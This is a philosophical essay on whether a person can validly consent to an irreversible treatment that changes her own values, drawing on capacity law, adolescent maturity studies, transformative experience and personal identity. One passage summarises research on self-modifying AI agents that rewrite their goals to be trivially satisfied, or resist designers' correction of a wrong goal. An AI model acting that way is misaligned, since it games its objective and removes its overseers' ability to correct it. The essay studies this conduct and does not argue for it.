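All these tests assess the person who is deciding. They mostly leave out other people's influence on the decision, which lawyers deal with separately under rules such as those on undue influence. *Cartwright v Cartwright*, one of the older judgments that the Queen's Bench discussed, is a partial exception. The judge upheld a will that someone had made while confined in an asylum, because making it was a rational act done in a rational way, but he insisted on complete proof that nobody had helped.

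His condition makes sense, because a sensible document is poor evidence of a sound mind if someone else could have composed it. The same is true of sensible answers. Edith's adviser could give her a clear description of the treatment's risks, a fair-sounding comparison with the alternatives, and a list of effects on her daily life. She would believe it all and repeat it sincerely. The MacArthur instruments score these things, so a high score is weaker evidence about Edith if the adviser has prepared her.

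Ability also doesn't guarantee resistance to manipulation. Di Fazio and colleagues gave people a test of suggestibility, designed to measure vulnerability to pressure under questioning. Those who scored better on understanding tended to be less suggestible, but the correlation was only −0.50, which leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Edith's adviser is also much subtler than an interrogator. The judge in the prosecutor example would have passed any test of capacity, but the prosecutor still got her to convict twice as many people as were guilty.

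Suppose a careful, independent psychiatrist assessed Edith twice, once on the evening after she shouted at her son and once on the morning after the requiem. She would probably pass both times, but she would consent the first time and refuse the second, with good reasons for each. The psychiatrist would have no grounds for rejecting either answer, and the adviser needs her to consent only once.

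## What maturity adds

No test of capacity requires Edith to wait, but a wiser person in her place might choose to. Someone who has often felt remorse knows that it fades within days, and may refuse to make any permanent decision until it has. This habit is part of maturity, the developed judgment, self-control and experience that a decision calls for.

Suppose Edith's sixteen-year-old son asks for the same treatment a week after his girlfriend leaves him. He can describe the treatment as accurately as his mother can, and he has all four abilities that assessors look for. Many people would still think him too young. He is miserable and wants the misery to stop. Two of his friends have had the treatment and keep telling him how good it is. He can say that the effects will last until he is eighty, but being eighty doesn't feel real to him. He also hasn't found out what he cares about most,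 so he can't tell how much of it he would lose along with his temper and his grief.

### Clear thinking and self-control

In 2009, the psychologist Laurence Steinberg and colleagues tested 935 Americans aged 10 to 30. Scores on tests of memory and verbal fluency levelled off at about 16, but psychosocial maturity, including impulse control, resistance to peers and thinking about the future, kept improving into the twenties. The researchers were partly defending the American Psychological Association, which had told the US Supreme Court that adolescents were mature enough to decide about abortion and, in a later case, too immature to face the death penalty. Steinberg and colleagues argued that both could be true because a girl considering an abortion usually has time to think and adults to consult, while teenagers often commit crimes on impulse and in groups.

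In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) looked for the same gap in 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 from eleven countries. To measure cognitive capacity, they had people repeat strings of digits backwards, do a working-memory task and produce as many words as possible in a minute. To measure psychosocial maturity, they combined a questionnaire about giving in to friends with three tasks: choosing between smaller sums now and larger sums later, playing a card game in which some decks lose money, and solving a puzzle while a computer timed how long people paused before their first move.

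Cognitive capacity rose steeply until about 16 and then levelled off in every country except Jordan, though in a few it rose slightly again towards 30. The pattern for psychosocial maturity varied much more between countries. It rose steadily with age in seven countries, levelled off in the twenties in the United States, and in Colombia peaked in the mid-twenties and then fell. In Jordan and Kenya it had no significant relationship with age. It therefore seems fairly general for reasoning to level off early, at least in the cities studied. The later growth of self-restraint may depend a good deal on what a society expects of its young people.

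Icenogle and colleagues recommend one legal age, perhaps 16, for decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercive influence, and another, 18 or older, for decisions where these are likely to affect judgment. The distinction is useful, but the results don't support 18 in particular, because psychosocial maturity was still rising at 30 in seven countries.

Age also explained only about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity, so averages are a poor guide to individuals. If scores follow a bell curve around a steady upward trend, a randomly chosen 25-year-old would outscore a randomly chosen 16-year-old only about 63% of the time, and an 18-year-old would do so only about 53% of the time. Some of this overlap must come from noise in the tests, and people's real self-control may differ more by age. But a law that treats 16-year-olds and 18-year-olds differently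 can't be justified on the grounds that most 18-year-olds are much more mature.

More recent studies suggest that maturity isn't a single quantity. *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence* (2022) used teenagers' bone development to separate physical maturity from age. Among teenagers of the same age, the more physically mature had better working memory and thought faster. Older teenagers had better verbal abilities regardless of physical maturity. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* (2022) followed 141 children from ages 11–14 to ages 14–18 and tested their self-control, risk-taking and responses to emotion. Boys who were far ahead in puberty had weaker self-control and took more risks than others their age. A boy who looks grown-up may therefore be ahead of his friends in some respects and behind them in others.

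Some relevant abilities develop even later. In *The mindful trajectory* (2023), young adults rated themselves better than adolescents did at understanding their own and other people's minds. This skill would help someone notice that an adviser had timed its advice to sway them, although self-ratings are weak evidence of the skill. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* (2020) reviews evidence that the brain keeps maturing in young adulthood and that cognitive abilities peak in people's thirties or later. A law that set adulthood at the end of all this development would treat most university graduates as minors.

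Edith is long past all these ages, but the distinction between calm and pressured decisions still applies to her, because adults also decide worse when upset. She could make this decision calmly over several months, but the adviser has arranged for her to make it in one bad evening.

### A birthday or an assessment

Lawmakers can ignore this variation and choose an age. Scott's *The Legal Construction of Childhood* gives a qualified defence of American law, which sets many different ages for different purposes. A primary-school pupil counts as an adult for some purposes, and a college student as a child for others. *Adulthood in Law and Culture* criticises the most general of these ages, the age of majority. American states lowered it from 21 to 18 in the twentieth century, although young people now need a long time to get the education and skills that employers want.

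A fixed age also helps guard against manipulation, because an adviser can coach someone to give mature-sounding answers but can't change their age.

*Crianças e uma agência desenvolvida* proposes testing each person's agency for the specific task, instead of using age, and applying the test to everyone. A capable twelve-year-old could gain rights and the responsibilities that go with them. Applied consistently, though, the test would also take some decisions away from adults who failed it.

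English courts have favoured individual assessment for children's medical treatment since *Gillick* (1985). In that case, a mother challenged official guidance that let doctors give girls under 16 contraception without telling their parents. The House of Lords upheld the guidance. Lord Scarman objected to courts imposing "fixed limits where nature knows only a continuous process". In his view, a child under 16 can consent once she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. For contraception, she would need to know about the drug and be mature enough to appreciate moral and family questions, such as her relationship with her parents and the emotional effects of a pregnancy or of ending one. Scarman admitted that this would leave the law uncertain and in the hands of doctors, but he trusted professional discipline to prevent abuse.

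In *Bell v Tavistock* (2021), the Court of Appeal applied *Gillick* to a treatment whose lasting effects were in dispute. The treatment was puberty blockers, drugs that suppress the physical changes of puberty, for children with gender dysphoria (distress at a mismatch between gender identity and sex at birth). The claimants were a former patient who regretted her treatment and the mother of a child on the waiting list. They argued that nobody under 18 could validly consent, so doctors should always have to ask a court first.

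In December 2020, the High Court rejected that argument but declared that a child under 16 would have to understand eight things, including the likelihood of going on to cross-sex hormones, the possible loss of fertility, and the effect on future relationships. The judges thought it highly unlikely that a child of 13 or under could do so, and they were very doubtful about 14- and 15-year-olds. For 16- and 17-year-olds, whose consent to treatment is by statute as effective as an adult's, they suggested that doctors might still want to involve a court.

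The Court of Appeal set the declaration aside in September 2021 and held that the High Court should not have given its guidance about ages. The judges said that under *Gillick*, doctors decide whether a particular child is competent, and a court that isn't considering a particular child can't generalise about what children of different ages understand. Some of the eight points were also disputed medical claims, which the High Court could not properly resolve in that kind of case. The Court of Appeal expressed no view on whether the treatment was wise.

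The 2024 restrictions on puberty blockers limited access to the treatment but did not change the *Gillick* rule on who judges a child's competence. NHS England stopped routinely offering the drugs for gender dysphoria, and that December the government made its ban on private prescriptions for new patients under 18 indefinite.

Letting doctors judge has a weakness, because the profession that offers a treatment also decides who can agree to it. In *Bell*, there were several checks on this. The hospitals made their own assessments after the clinic's, parents also had to consent, and doctors who cut corners risked disciplinary action or a lawsuit. If Edith's adviser assessed her son's maturity, nobody could check its work.

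### A will of one's own

These rules don't explain why immaturity should take away anyone's right to decide. Adults often make foolish choices, and other people mostly have to put up with it. Tamar Schapiro's *Childhood and Personhood* (2003) gives the example of a father who lets his two-year-old daughter choose her pyjamas. If she picks a pair that is too thin for a cold night, he will try to persuade her and then, if necessary, overrule her. If he did the same to his wife, she could rightly object that he was treating her like a child, even if he was right that her pyjamas were too thin.

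Schapiro distinguishes two arguments for the father's authority over his daughter. One, the proficiency argument, is that children choose badly. Schapiro thinks this can't justify his authority to anyone who believes adults are entitled to choose badly. The activist Howard Cohen (not the Cohen who studies manipulation) accepted that children are poor at deciding and concluded only that they should have advisers, as adults have lawyers. Children could then turn the advice down.

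Schapiro prefers the attributability argument, according to which a child's choices are not yet fully her own. It draws on Kant's idea that animals act on instinct, while human beings can step back from an impulse and ask whether to follow it. To answer that question, adults can rely on principles and commitments of their own, but children are still working theirs out. According to PLATO's *what is a child*, which summarises an earlier paper by Schapiro, an adult doesn't need a principle for every occasion but does need a "plan of life". A child who insists on something is therefore more like someone making a proposal than giving an order. Overruling her doesn't wrong her as it would wrong an adult, because she has not yet become the person whose authority it would override.

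Schapiro compares this to how we might treat a severely depressed friend who suddenly wants to quit a job she loves. We may feel entitled to stop her because we think the decision comes from her illness and she is no longer herself. The difference is that a child is not yet herself.

The account fits toddlers much better than teenagers. Many sixteen-year-olds have firm commitments, and many forty-year-olds have nothing like a plan of life. Schapiro answers in part that the argument justifies a general practice, not each use of it. It explains why adults decide which freedoms children get, and adults can then consider how well a particular child chooses. Somebody must still decide when the practice should stop applying to Edith's son. *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children* (Gheaus 2015) places Schapiro in a tradition going back to Aristotle that treats childhood as a state of lacking something.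 That view makes it hard to say what a child would lose by becoming an adult overnight.

In Schapiro's view, adults also have to earn their authority by looking after children's interests better than children would if they followed their own impulses. One of those interests is learning to govern themselves. That interest counts against giving the treatment to Edith's son, even if it would make him happier. He is still finding out what is worth being angry or sad about, and the treatment would settle much of that for him.

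### Minds without a human life course

Age is a tolerably good sign that a human being is ready for an irreversible change, because by their mid-twenties most people have a fairly mature brain, some practice at making decisions, and experience of living with the results. Other minds might have one of these without the others. A person might live for a thousand years, a digital mind might be a copy of someone aged fifty, and a new mind might have adult abilities from its first day. We would need some other sign that such minds were ready, and every obvious candidate would include some minds that aren't ready and exclude some that are.

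| Sign of maturity | Whom it would wrongly admit | Whom it would wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived | Someone who has spent two centuries in one routine | A faithful copy of a thoughtful woman of fifty, if we count from the day of copying |
| Experience of similar, smaller changes | Someone whose earlier changes made him less cautious | Someone who has never altered herself but has thought hard about it |
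| Values that stay stable over time | A fanatic, or a mind whose maker fixed its values | Someone who left a strict sect last year after long reflection |
| Demonstrated understanding of the change | Someone whom the adviser has coached | Almost everyone, if they must know what the change feels like |

It isn't even clear how to count years. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human one would live through a century in about five weeks. It could do a great deal of thinking in that time, but it would not have seen how a friend's marriage or career turned out. For someone with a thousand years to live, the age of maturity depends on what age is supposed to measure. Twenty-five years may be plenty if it measures the development of ability, but if it measures the share of life behind them, the equivalent of eighteen in an eighty-year life is 225.

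Experience of smaller changes is the most directly relevant to the decision. If Edith had once taken a mild calming drug for a month, she would know something about placidity that she couldn't learn from a description. But a pleasant month might mislead her about what forty years of placidity would be like, and each change also alters the person who judges the next one.

Stability is good evidence that values are someone's own only if those values could have changed. If Edith has cared about the same things for twenty years, through arguments, bereavements and new friends, her values are probably her own. A new mind has no such history. Its maker may have given it values that never waver, and on Schapiro's account its choices would hardly be its own if it couldn't question those values. People get their values from others too, but they can usually question what their parents taught them.

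Demonstrated understanding is the criterion closest to what Scarman wanted, and it applies to any kind of mind. An assessor could ask someone to predict the change's drawbacks and answer objections to it. Yudkowsky's stricter idea, that people should be able to build a power themselves before using it, would bar nearly everyone from using nearly any power.

We could require all four signs. Suppose each wrongly admits 20% of immature applicants and wrongly excludes 10% of mature ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Requiring all four would then admit about one immature applicant in 600, but it would turn away 34% of the mature ones. That may be acceptable for an optional, permanent change if the people turned away can apply again. But the mistakes would not be independent for a mind designed to pass, because its maker could give it false memories of a long life, steady values and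 several successful changes.

Franklin-Hall (2013) argues in *On Becoming an Adult* that two people can have the same general psychological attributes and still deserve different treatment because one of them is at the beginning of life. On this view, a newly made adult might need some protection from permanent choices even if it passed every such test. But a child's restrictions lead to a familiar kind of adulthood, and it is unclear what a new mind with adult abilities would be waiting for. It would be absurd to treat a faithful copy as a newborn, because it remembers the original's life and has its commitments.

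### An adult beside a much greater mind

Maturity may also depend on other people's abilities. In a chapter quoted in the Overcoming Bias post *Future Incompetence*, the philosopher Daniel Wikler observes that people with mild intellectual disabilities may manage well on some farms but not in a city, because the majority has arranged the city to suit itself. If most people enhanced their intelligence and rearranged society again, ordinary adults could become incompetent without changing. Wikler concludes that the enhanced would be entitled to restrict the rights of ordinary adults for those adults' own good. Robin Hanson, who writes the blog, asks whether people who favour paternalism now would accept it from much cleverer people in the future.

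*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* rejects Wikler's conclusion. It argues that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberty of incompetent ones, but doesn't let enhanced people restrict the liberty of normal ones. Competence is then a threshold, and it doesn't matter how far above it anyone else is. *Epistocratic Paternalism* allows more interference. Knowing better may justify taking charge, though not on its own. The other person's competence must also be sufficiently low, and the person taking charge must do sufficiently better. Edith's adviser would do better than she would at many things, but her competence is low only compared with the adviser's, and by that measure everyone's is.

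Edith's position resembles a child's in some ways. The adviser can predict what she will notice and ask for, as the babysitter can with the boy. It also decides what she may choose from, as the father did when he ruled out the thin pyjamas. She can't follow all its reasons, and it may foresee dangers that she can't imagine.

The resemblance is weaker as a justification for the adviser's authority. On Schapiro's account, adults may govern children because children don't yet have a will of their own to speak for them. Edith has one, and living next to someone cleverer doesn't change that. Only the proficiency argument applies to her, and it would apply equally to any adult whose neighbour was wiser. If the adviser said that remorse had taken over and she wasn't herself that evening, then her consent wouldn't be hers either, and the adviser should have ignored it.

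Children also grow up. Schrag (1977), in *The Child in the Moral Order*, imagines a traveller among the Namuh ("human" spelled backwards), where strong, clever people called T's rule weaker people called D's. The T's explain that D's can't choose what is best for themselves, and that they inflict pain on them out of love. Nearly everyone would condemn this society, although adults say much the same about children. The traveller has heard that D's are eventually freed but doubts it, because he saw it happen only once in two months. The human version is tolerable because a child's subjection does end. The adults in charge were also once children themselves. Edith, however, will never catch up with her adviser, and it has never been in her position.

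The comparison wouldn't help the adviser even if it were exact. Nobody thinks a babysitter may permanently alter a boy's temperament because he agreed. If Edith is like a child beside the adviser, her agreement can't authorise the treatment, and if she isn't, the adviser has no parental authority to steer her towards it.

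## Consenting to a change in one's own values

If Edith is an adult with authority over her own life, the decision about the treatment is hers. Informed consent is supposed to let her compare the options by what matters to her, but this treatment, unlike most, would change what matters to her. Someone who agrees to a knee operation hates pain beforehand and will still hate it afterwards, so they judge the result by the same standards they used to decide. Edith now thinks that grieving for the dead is part of having loved them, but after the treatment she may think her grieving was a waste of time.

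### An experience nobody can preview

In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. The many vampires you have questioned all recommend it. A friend who has accepted is sure you will be happy too, but says that only a vampire can understand what is good about being one.

Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person in two ways. It teaches them what something is like, which they could not have learned without having the experience, and it changes some of their core preferences. Paul's real examples include having a child, joining the military and emigrating. The argument about choosing such an experience runs roughly as follows:

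1. To choose rationally in the usual way, you estimate how likely each outcome is and how good it would be for you, then compare the options' expected values.
2. In many personal decisions, how good an outcome would be for you depends largely on what it would be like to live through it.
3. You can't know what a transformative experience is like until you have had it.
4. So you can't say how good it would be for you, and the calculation lacks one of its inputs.
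5. The experience would also change your preferences, so even if you knew what it was like, you would still have to decide whether to value it by your old preferences or your new ones.

You can calculate the average value of a bet only if you know how much you would gain or lose from each outcome. An even chance of winning $105 or losing $100, for example, is worth 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = $2.50 on average. Suppose Edith learns that 80% of people find placidity restful and 20% find it dull. She can use 0.8 and 0.2 as the probabilities, but she can't finish the calculation because she doesn't know how good or bad either state would be for her. A larger survey would improve the percentages but wouldn't solve this problem.

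Paul's solution is to ask instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. You can answer that without knowing what you will find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* raises two objections. Curiosity seems a poor reason to have a child, who will have to live with the result, and curiosity doesn't help anyone choose between two transformative experiences. Edith's son could raise the first objection to her treatment. Edith might also wonder how much she would enjoy the discovery, since a placid person may not find it very interesting.

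### Asking people who have been through it

Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a person can know in advance what parenthood is like. Harman had helped to look after a much younger sister and had watched a close friend raise a baby, and loving a child then felt much as expected. Paul replies that, if so, parenthood wasn't transformative for Harman, who had already had the crucial experience. This keeps the definition intact, but it means that the same event can be transformative for one person and not for another. Edith has had calm weeks, so she knows something about being calm, but not what it is like to stay calm on hearing that a friend has died.

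Harman also argues that you can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Suppose everyone who has opened a box says it gave them an amazing experience they could never have imagined, and they all seem to be living more fulfilling lives. You would be rational to open it even if you had no idea what was inside. Paul answers that you would be relying on other people's valuations, and that a choice about who you will become should rest on your own.

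That seems too strict, since people can sensibly trust others about many things they haven't tried. But Harman's example works partly because you can see that the people who opened the box are doing well by your own standards. With the vampires, you can't tell whether they have found something wonderful or the bite has altered their desires. Edith has the same trouble with people who have had the treatment, because the treatment itself produces the contentment she sees in them.

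Edith also has to know whether the people who had the treatment are like her. Sarah Moss, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, argues that you can't know your own chances from a percentage if you can't rule out belonging to an exceptional group. Of the twenty people the adviser knows about, twelve, or 60%, are glad they had the treatment. If five of the twenty cared about music as much as Edith does, and only one of those five is glad, then 60% is probably too high an estimate of her chance of being glad.

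### Why "I'll be glad I did it" is weak evidence

The adviser could tell Edith, truthfully, that she will be glad she accepted. People often reason this way about smaller matters. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of choosing to work on a paper instead of seeing a film because you will be glad tomorrow that you did. This is good reasoning, because you care more about the paper than the film both tonight and tomorrow.

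The same reasoning fails for a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. She correctly predicts that she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. She could reasonably be glad later that she had the baby, because by then she would love the child and be glad that the child exists. But she doesn't love that child yet, so she can't use that love as a reason now, and her life would probably go much better if she waited.

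Harman uses such cases to reject a principle called Reflection for Desires. It holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and expect to be at least as good a judge then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle is more plausible for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth about a given question stays the same. But what is reasonable to prefer can change, because the people we love and our own characters change.

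Another of Harman's cases is closer to Edith's. A person who rather likes being lazy and challenging authority considers joining the army reserves. Service would make them tougher and more respectful, and would also make them value those traits. Harman thinks that this predicted approval is no reason to join. Similarly, Edith's future approval of her placidity is no reason for her to become placid, even if that approval is not unreasonable.

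If she refuses, she may well be glad of that too in ten years, because she can still weep at a requiem. Harman also denies that being glad either way means she can't choose badly. The fourteen-year-old would be glad whichever she chose, but having the baby now would still be a bad choice.

In Harman's most controversial case, parents decline a cure for their baby's deafness because they will later love the deaf adult their child becomes. Harman believes deafness is worse than hearing, while some disability advocates regard it as merely a difference. The fourteen-year-old's case is enough to support the objection to Reflection for Desires, whoever is right about deafness.

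Other people's reports can still be useful. Harman suggests asking them why they are glad. Edith learns little about whether the treatment was a good idea from a woman who says that otherwise she wouldn't be the person she is. She learns much more if a woman tells her that her son now brings his friends home and that she misses being moved by music.

### Judging by present or later values

The choice between old and new values also comes up for artificial agents that can rewrite their own goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analyse it mathematically. Their agents have a utility function, u, which gives each thing that happens a score between 0 and 1. They choose whatever has the highest expected total, with later scores usually counting for less. The researchers compare agents that calculate this total in different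 ways:

hedonistic total = the expected sum of u_later(what happens)

realistic total = the expected sum of u_now(what happens)

A hedonistic agent judges each future by the goals it will have in that future. A realistic agent judges by its present goals and takes into account that different goals would make it act differently. An ignorant agent also judges by its present goals but assumes it will go on acting as it does now.

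In the researchers' example, an agent whose goal is to win at chess finds a bug that lets it change that goal, so that every position gets the maximum score. Suppose it expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it leaves its goal alone. If it changes the goal, it will stop trying and win only 10. Ignoring the discount on later games, the totals are:

| Kind of agent | Keeps its goal | Changes its goal | What it does |
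|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Changes it |
| Realistic | 60 | 10 | Keeps it |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Either |

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. A hedonistic agent has no better option than giving itself a goal that everything satisfies. An ignorant agent may damage itself by accident, because it sees no difference between the options. A realistic agent only makes changes that serve its original goal at least as well, such as rewriting itself to think faster.

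The realistic rule is clearly the best of the three for a machine that is supposed to win at chess, but it works less well for a person who wants to improve. Suppose a father has ten free hours a week. He values an hour of extra work at 3 points and an hour with his children at 1, so he spends all ten hours working and gets 30 points. He suspects he has these values the wrong way round. Therapy would reverse them, and he would then spend all ten hours with his children.

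By his present values, the new life is worth only 10 points, so under the realistic rule he should refuse. By his later values it is worth 30, as much as his present life is worth to him now, so the hedonistic rule ranks the two lives equally. It would also rank them equally if the change turned a devoted father into a workaholic. A drug that made him value staring at a wall at 5 points an hour would rank above either change. The realistic rule treats his present values as final, while the hedonistic rule favours whatever values are easiest to satisfy. Neither rule takes into account whether his children really do matter more than extra work.

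Everitt and colleagues point out a similar problem with realistic agents. If the designers gave such an agent the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to correct that goal. If its goal was supposed to change as it learned more, it would want to modify itself to stop learning.

The father's present values could favour the therapy if they included a wish to be a good father. If he gave that wish 25 points, the new life would be worth 35 and he would accept. But he has only a rough idea of what a good father is. Agnes Callard describes how people act on such rough ideas. Someone who wants to appreciate wine cannot yet taste what experts taste, but can still have a provisional reason to practise and can refine it along the way. Her account describes well how someone might learn patience over several years, but it fits Edith's treatment poorly, because the treatment would happen all at once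 and give her no chance to correct her idea of what she was aiming at.

### Counting every self

Edith could combine the sets of values instead of choosing one. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew developed this idea after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. He suggests treating yourself in such decisions as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. You weight how much each self values each option, then choose the option with the highest total.

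Suppose that Edith's selves would score her life as follows, with her later self judging by the values it would have in each case:

| | Edith at twenty | Edith now | Edith later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the treatment | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| With the treatment | 2 | 4 | 9 |

If she gives these selves weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the treatment scores 0.4 + 1.6 + 3.6 = 5.6, and she should refuse it. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, it scores 6.8, and she should accept. Pettigrew's method also allows for uncertainty about her later values. She can find out how other people's values changed and weight each possible later self by its probability.

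This improves on the hedonistic rule because it also counts the views of her past and present selves. But she still needs a reason for choosing one set of weights over another, and her present self has to choose them. Even with the first set, a treatment that made her later self score her life at 12 instead of 9 would win, so a very satisfied later self can still outweigh the others.

The 9 and the 4 may not be comparable either. A placid woman who calls her life a 9 may mean something different by that score than Edith does now. Pettigrew tries to put different selves' scores on a common scale, but Paul doubts that such comparisons make sense. Paul also objects that the method treats your future selves like other people with whom you have to compromise, even though you will become one of them. That objection seems weaker, because people who save for retirement already balance present wishes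 against later ones. But they can assume they will still want food and heating at eighty, while Edith can't assume she will still want to grieve.

### Motives that protect themselves

The father's numbers also show why he might never return to his old values. Before the therapy, changing would lower his score from 30 to 10 by his old values. Afterward, changing back would lower it from 30 to 10 by his new ones. If he always judged by his present values, he would refuse both changes and keep whichever values he already had.

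Bostrom and Shulman warn about self-protecting motives, and are particularly worried about pressure from employers, religious authorities, political movements or friends to adopt extreme loyalty to a group. A person who has become completely loyal to a party will regard a drug that reduces loyalty as a temptation to betray it. If friends ask whether he is happy with his new loyalty, he will truthfully say that he is.

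Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that changing a man's motives was right. If it was right, there is a 95% chance that he will be content afterwards. If it was wrong, there is still a 90% chance, because he will judge the change by his new motives. Hearing that he is content should raise our estimate only to about 51%. Hearing that he regrets the change should lower it to about 33%, since regret is informative when the change itself tends to remove it.

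People resist losing good motives as well as bad ones. Parents who love their children would refuse a pill that ended that love, and this doesn't make their love suspect. Bostrom and Shulman also expect mental modification to help people break unwanted habits, and someone who has lost all interest in gambling has no reason to want it back. Being content with one's values is poor evidence that they are good, even when they are, so we have to look at other evidence, such as what the person now does for other people or whether they still notice when things go wrong.

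Bostrom and Shulman think we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of having been created. Otherwise, a maker could justify giving a mind almost any life by designing the mind to endorse it.

The same problem affects the usual defence of nudges, which is that they help people choose what they themselves will judge to be best. Pettigrew discusses Paul and Sunstein's objection that a nudge towards a transformative experience may pass this test only because the experience changed the person's values. He uses his weighting of selves to design a replacement test. On such a test, Edith's gratitude would count in the adviser's favour, but her earlier reluctance would also count against the adviser.

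### Promises that bind a later self

If Edith can't rely on her later judgment, she might try to restrict it in advance. Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who expects to inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

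In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to release him. Normally, the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. There are exceptions when something clouds their judgment, as when a smoker who made you promise to withhold cigarettes begs for one. But the husband is calm and sane. His wife may still feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that the cynic in front of her can't release her from it.

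Parfit's theory of personal identity makes the wife's feeling more plausible, though he doesn't claim it proves her right. The theory holds that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character. Because these connections vary in strength, we can sometimes speak of a person's successive selves, much as we speak of Anglo-Saxon and medieval England.

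Parfit's illustrations of this way of speaking include a passage from Proust that could be about Edith. The narrator dreads losing the people he loves, but he dreads even more that he will stop minding their loss. He thinks that this "would be in a real sense the death of ourself".

Suppose Edith has the treatment, keeps the antidote, and makes her sister promise to give it to her if she ever becomes indifferent to her son. Two years later the sister thinks this has happened, but Edith, who is lucid, declines the antidote. To keep her promise, the sister would have to drug Edith against her will. A person's earlier wishes are a much better reason for withholding help than for using force, so the sister has a weaker case for keeping her promise than the Russian's wife, who only has to refuse to sign something.

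The idea of successive selves also weakens Edith's original consent. If the placid woman will be almost a different person, Edith is partly deciding on someone else's behalf. Parfit suggests that a promise may bind only the self who makes it. If Edith claims that her later self is too different to release her sister from the promise, she can't easily also claim the right to choose that self's temperament.

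### A patient who could be asked in both states

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man, treated in the Netherlands, whose judgment changed with the settings of electrodes implanted in his brain. The electrodes delivered deep brain stimulation for advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after the operation, the stimulation was making him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make decisions. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his insight returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became much worse.

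The patient had to choose between living without the stimulation, mentally competent but severely physically disabled, and living with it, able to move but manic and in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors asked him while the stimulation was off and he was competent. He chose the stimulation and the hospital.

It was right to ask him in his unaltered state, because he couldn't weigh the options while manic. He also had some experience of both lives, which Edith doesn't. But he agreed, while competent, to lose his competence, so asking the unaltered self doesn't always protect that self. He may have accepted the mania because he wanted to be able to move, so we shouldn't conclude that he preferred the values he had while manic.

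The state without stimulation wasn't neutral either. A man who can barely move is likely to feel the value of movement strongly, just as Edith feels the harm her temper does most strongly on the evening after she has shouted at her son. Where someone can safely switch between states, it would be better to ask them more than once, to see whether the answer depends on how bad that day is.

Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, argue that doctors should use the reversibility of brain stimulation to find out what patients authentically want. They distinguish treatments that affect whether a patient can decide from treatments that affect which option a patient picks. The Dutch case is mainly of the first kind, so it is fairly easy to say who should answer. Edith's case is of the second kind. She would be competent both before and after the treatment but might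 give opposite answers, and the Dutch case gives us no reason to think the earlier answer must be better.

There is still a practical reason to give Edith's earlier self a veto, because a refusal, unlike the treatment, can be reversed later. Before the treatment, someone other than the adviser should ask her whether she wants it, on ordinary days as well as bad ones, and if possible after a reversible trial.

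### Wanting to become a radically different being

Transhumanists hope to use technology to become posthuman. *Bioethics and Transhumanism* (Porter, 2017) describes posthumans as having physical, mental and emotional capacities so different from ours that they are no longer clearly human. In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia*, a posthuman tells present-day people that its feelings are as far beyond human feeling as its thoughts are beyond human thought. Paul's vampire problem applies here too, with a larger gap between the person choosing the change and the posthuman they would become.

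Critics doubt that anyone could want to become posthuman for their own sake. Chan, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, raises this doubt about Pascal's Wager, the argument that you should try to believe in God because the reward might be infinite happiness. If faith would turn you into a different person in every way that matters to you, that person would get the happiness, not you. By the same reasoning, a posthuman's bliss may be no more use to you than a stranger's. Porter adds that if posthumans were as far above us as we are above beetles, they might not regard us as persons at all. Someone who became posthuman to have more time with their friends could end up caring no more for them than for insects.

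Others reply that people can become very different without ceasing to exist. Chan accepts that the later person may be literally the same individual, with different goals and preferences. Most adults have little in common with themselves at four, but few think growing up was a kind of death. The change was gradual, and each year's self was closely connected to the last.

Going slowly makes a change easier to approve of, but doesn't settle whether the result is worth having. If each of twenty steps preserves 90% of what a person cares about, only about 12% remains at the end, even though each step seemed small to the person taking it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that decisions this big can't be fully rational, but that it is reasonable to make them less abrupt and keep them reversible. For someone whose aims may change along the way, reversibility is probably more valuable than going slowly,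 as long as they would still be willing to go back.

Intuitions about when a person has become someone else also call for caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes experiments in which people treated moral character and personality as the most central parts of the self, and saw a change as more drastic when it was undesirable. So when Edith's sister protests that the placid woman wouldn't really be Edith, she may partly mean that she would like the placid woman less.

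Even if Chan is right about self-interest, people can want things for other reasons. Edith might want her son to have a calm mother, even one she would hardly recognise as herself. That could be a rational and generous reason to accept the treatment. But she would then be making a sacrifice, and the adviser couldn't honestly recommend the treatment as a way of becoming happier.

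## What irreversibility adds, and the safeguards it calls for

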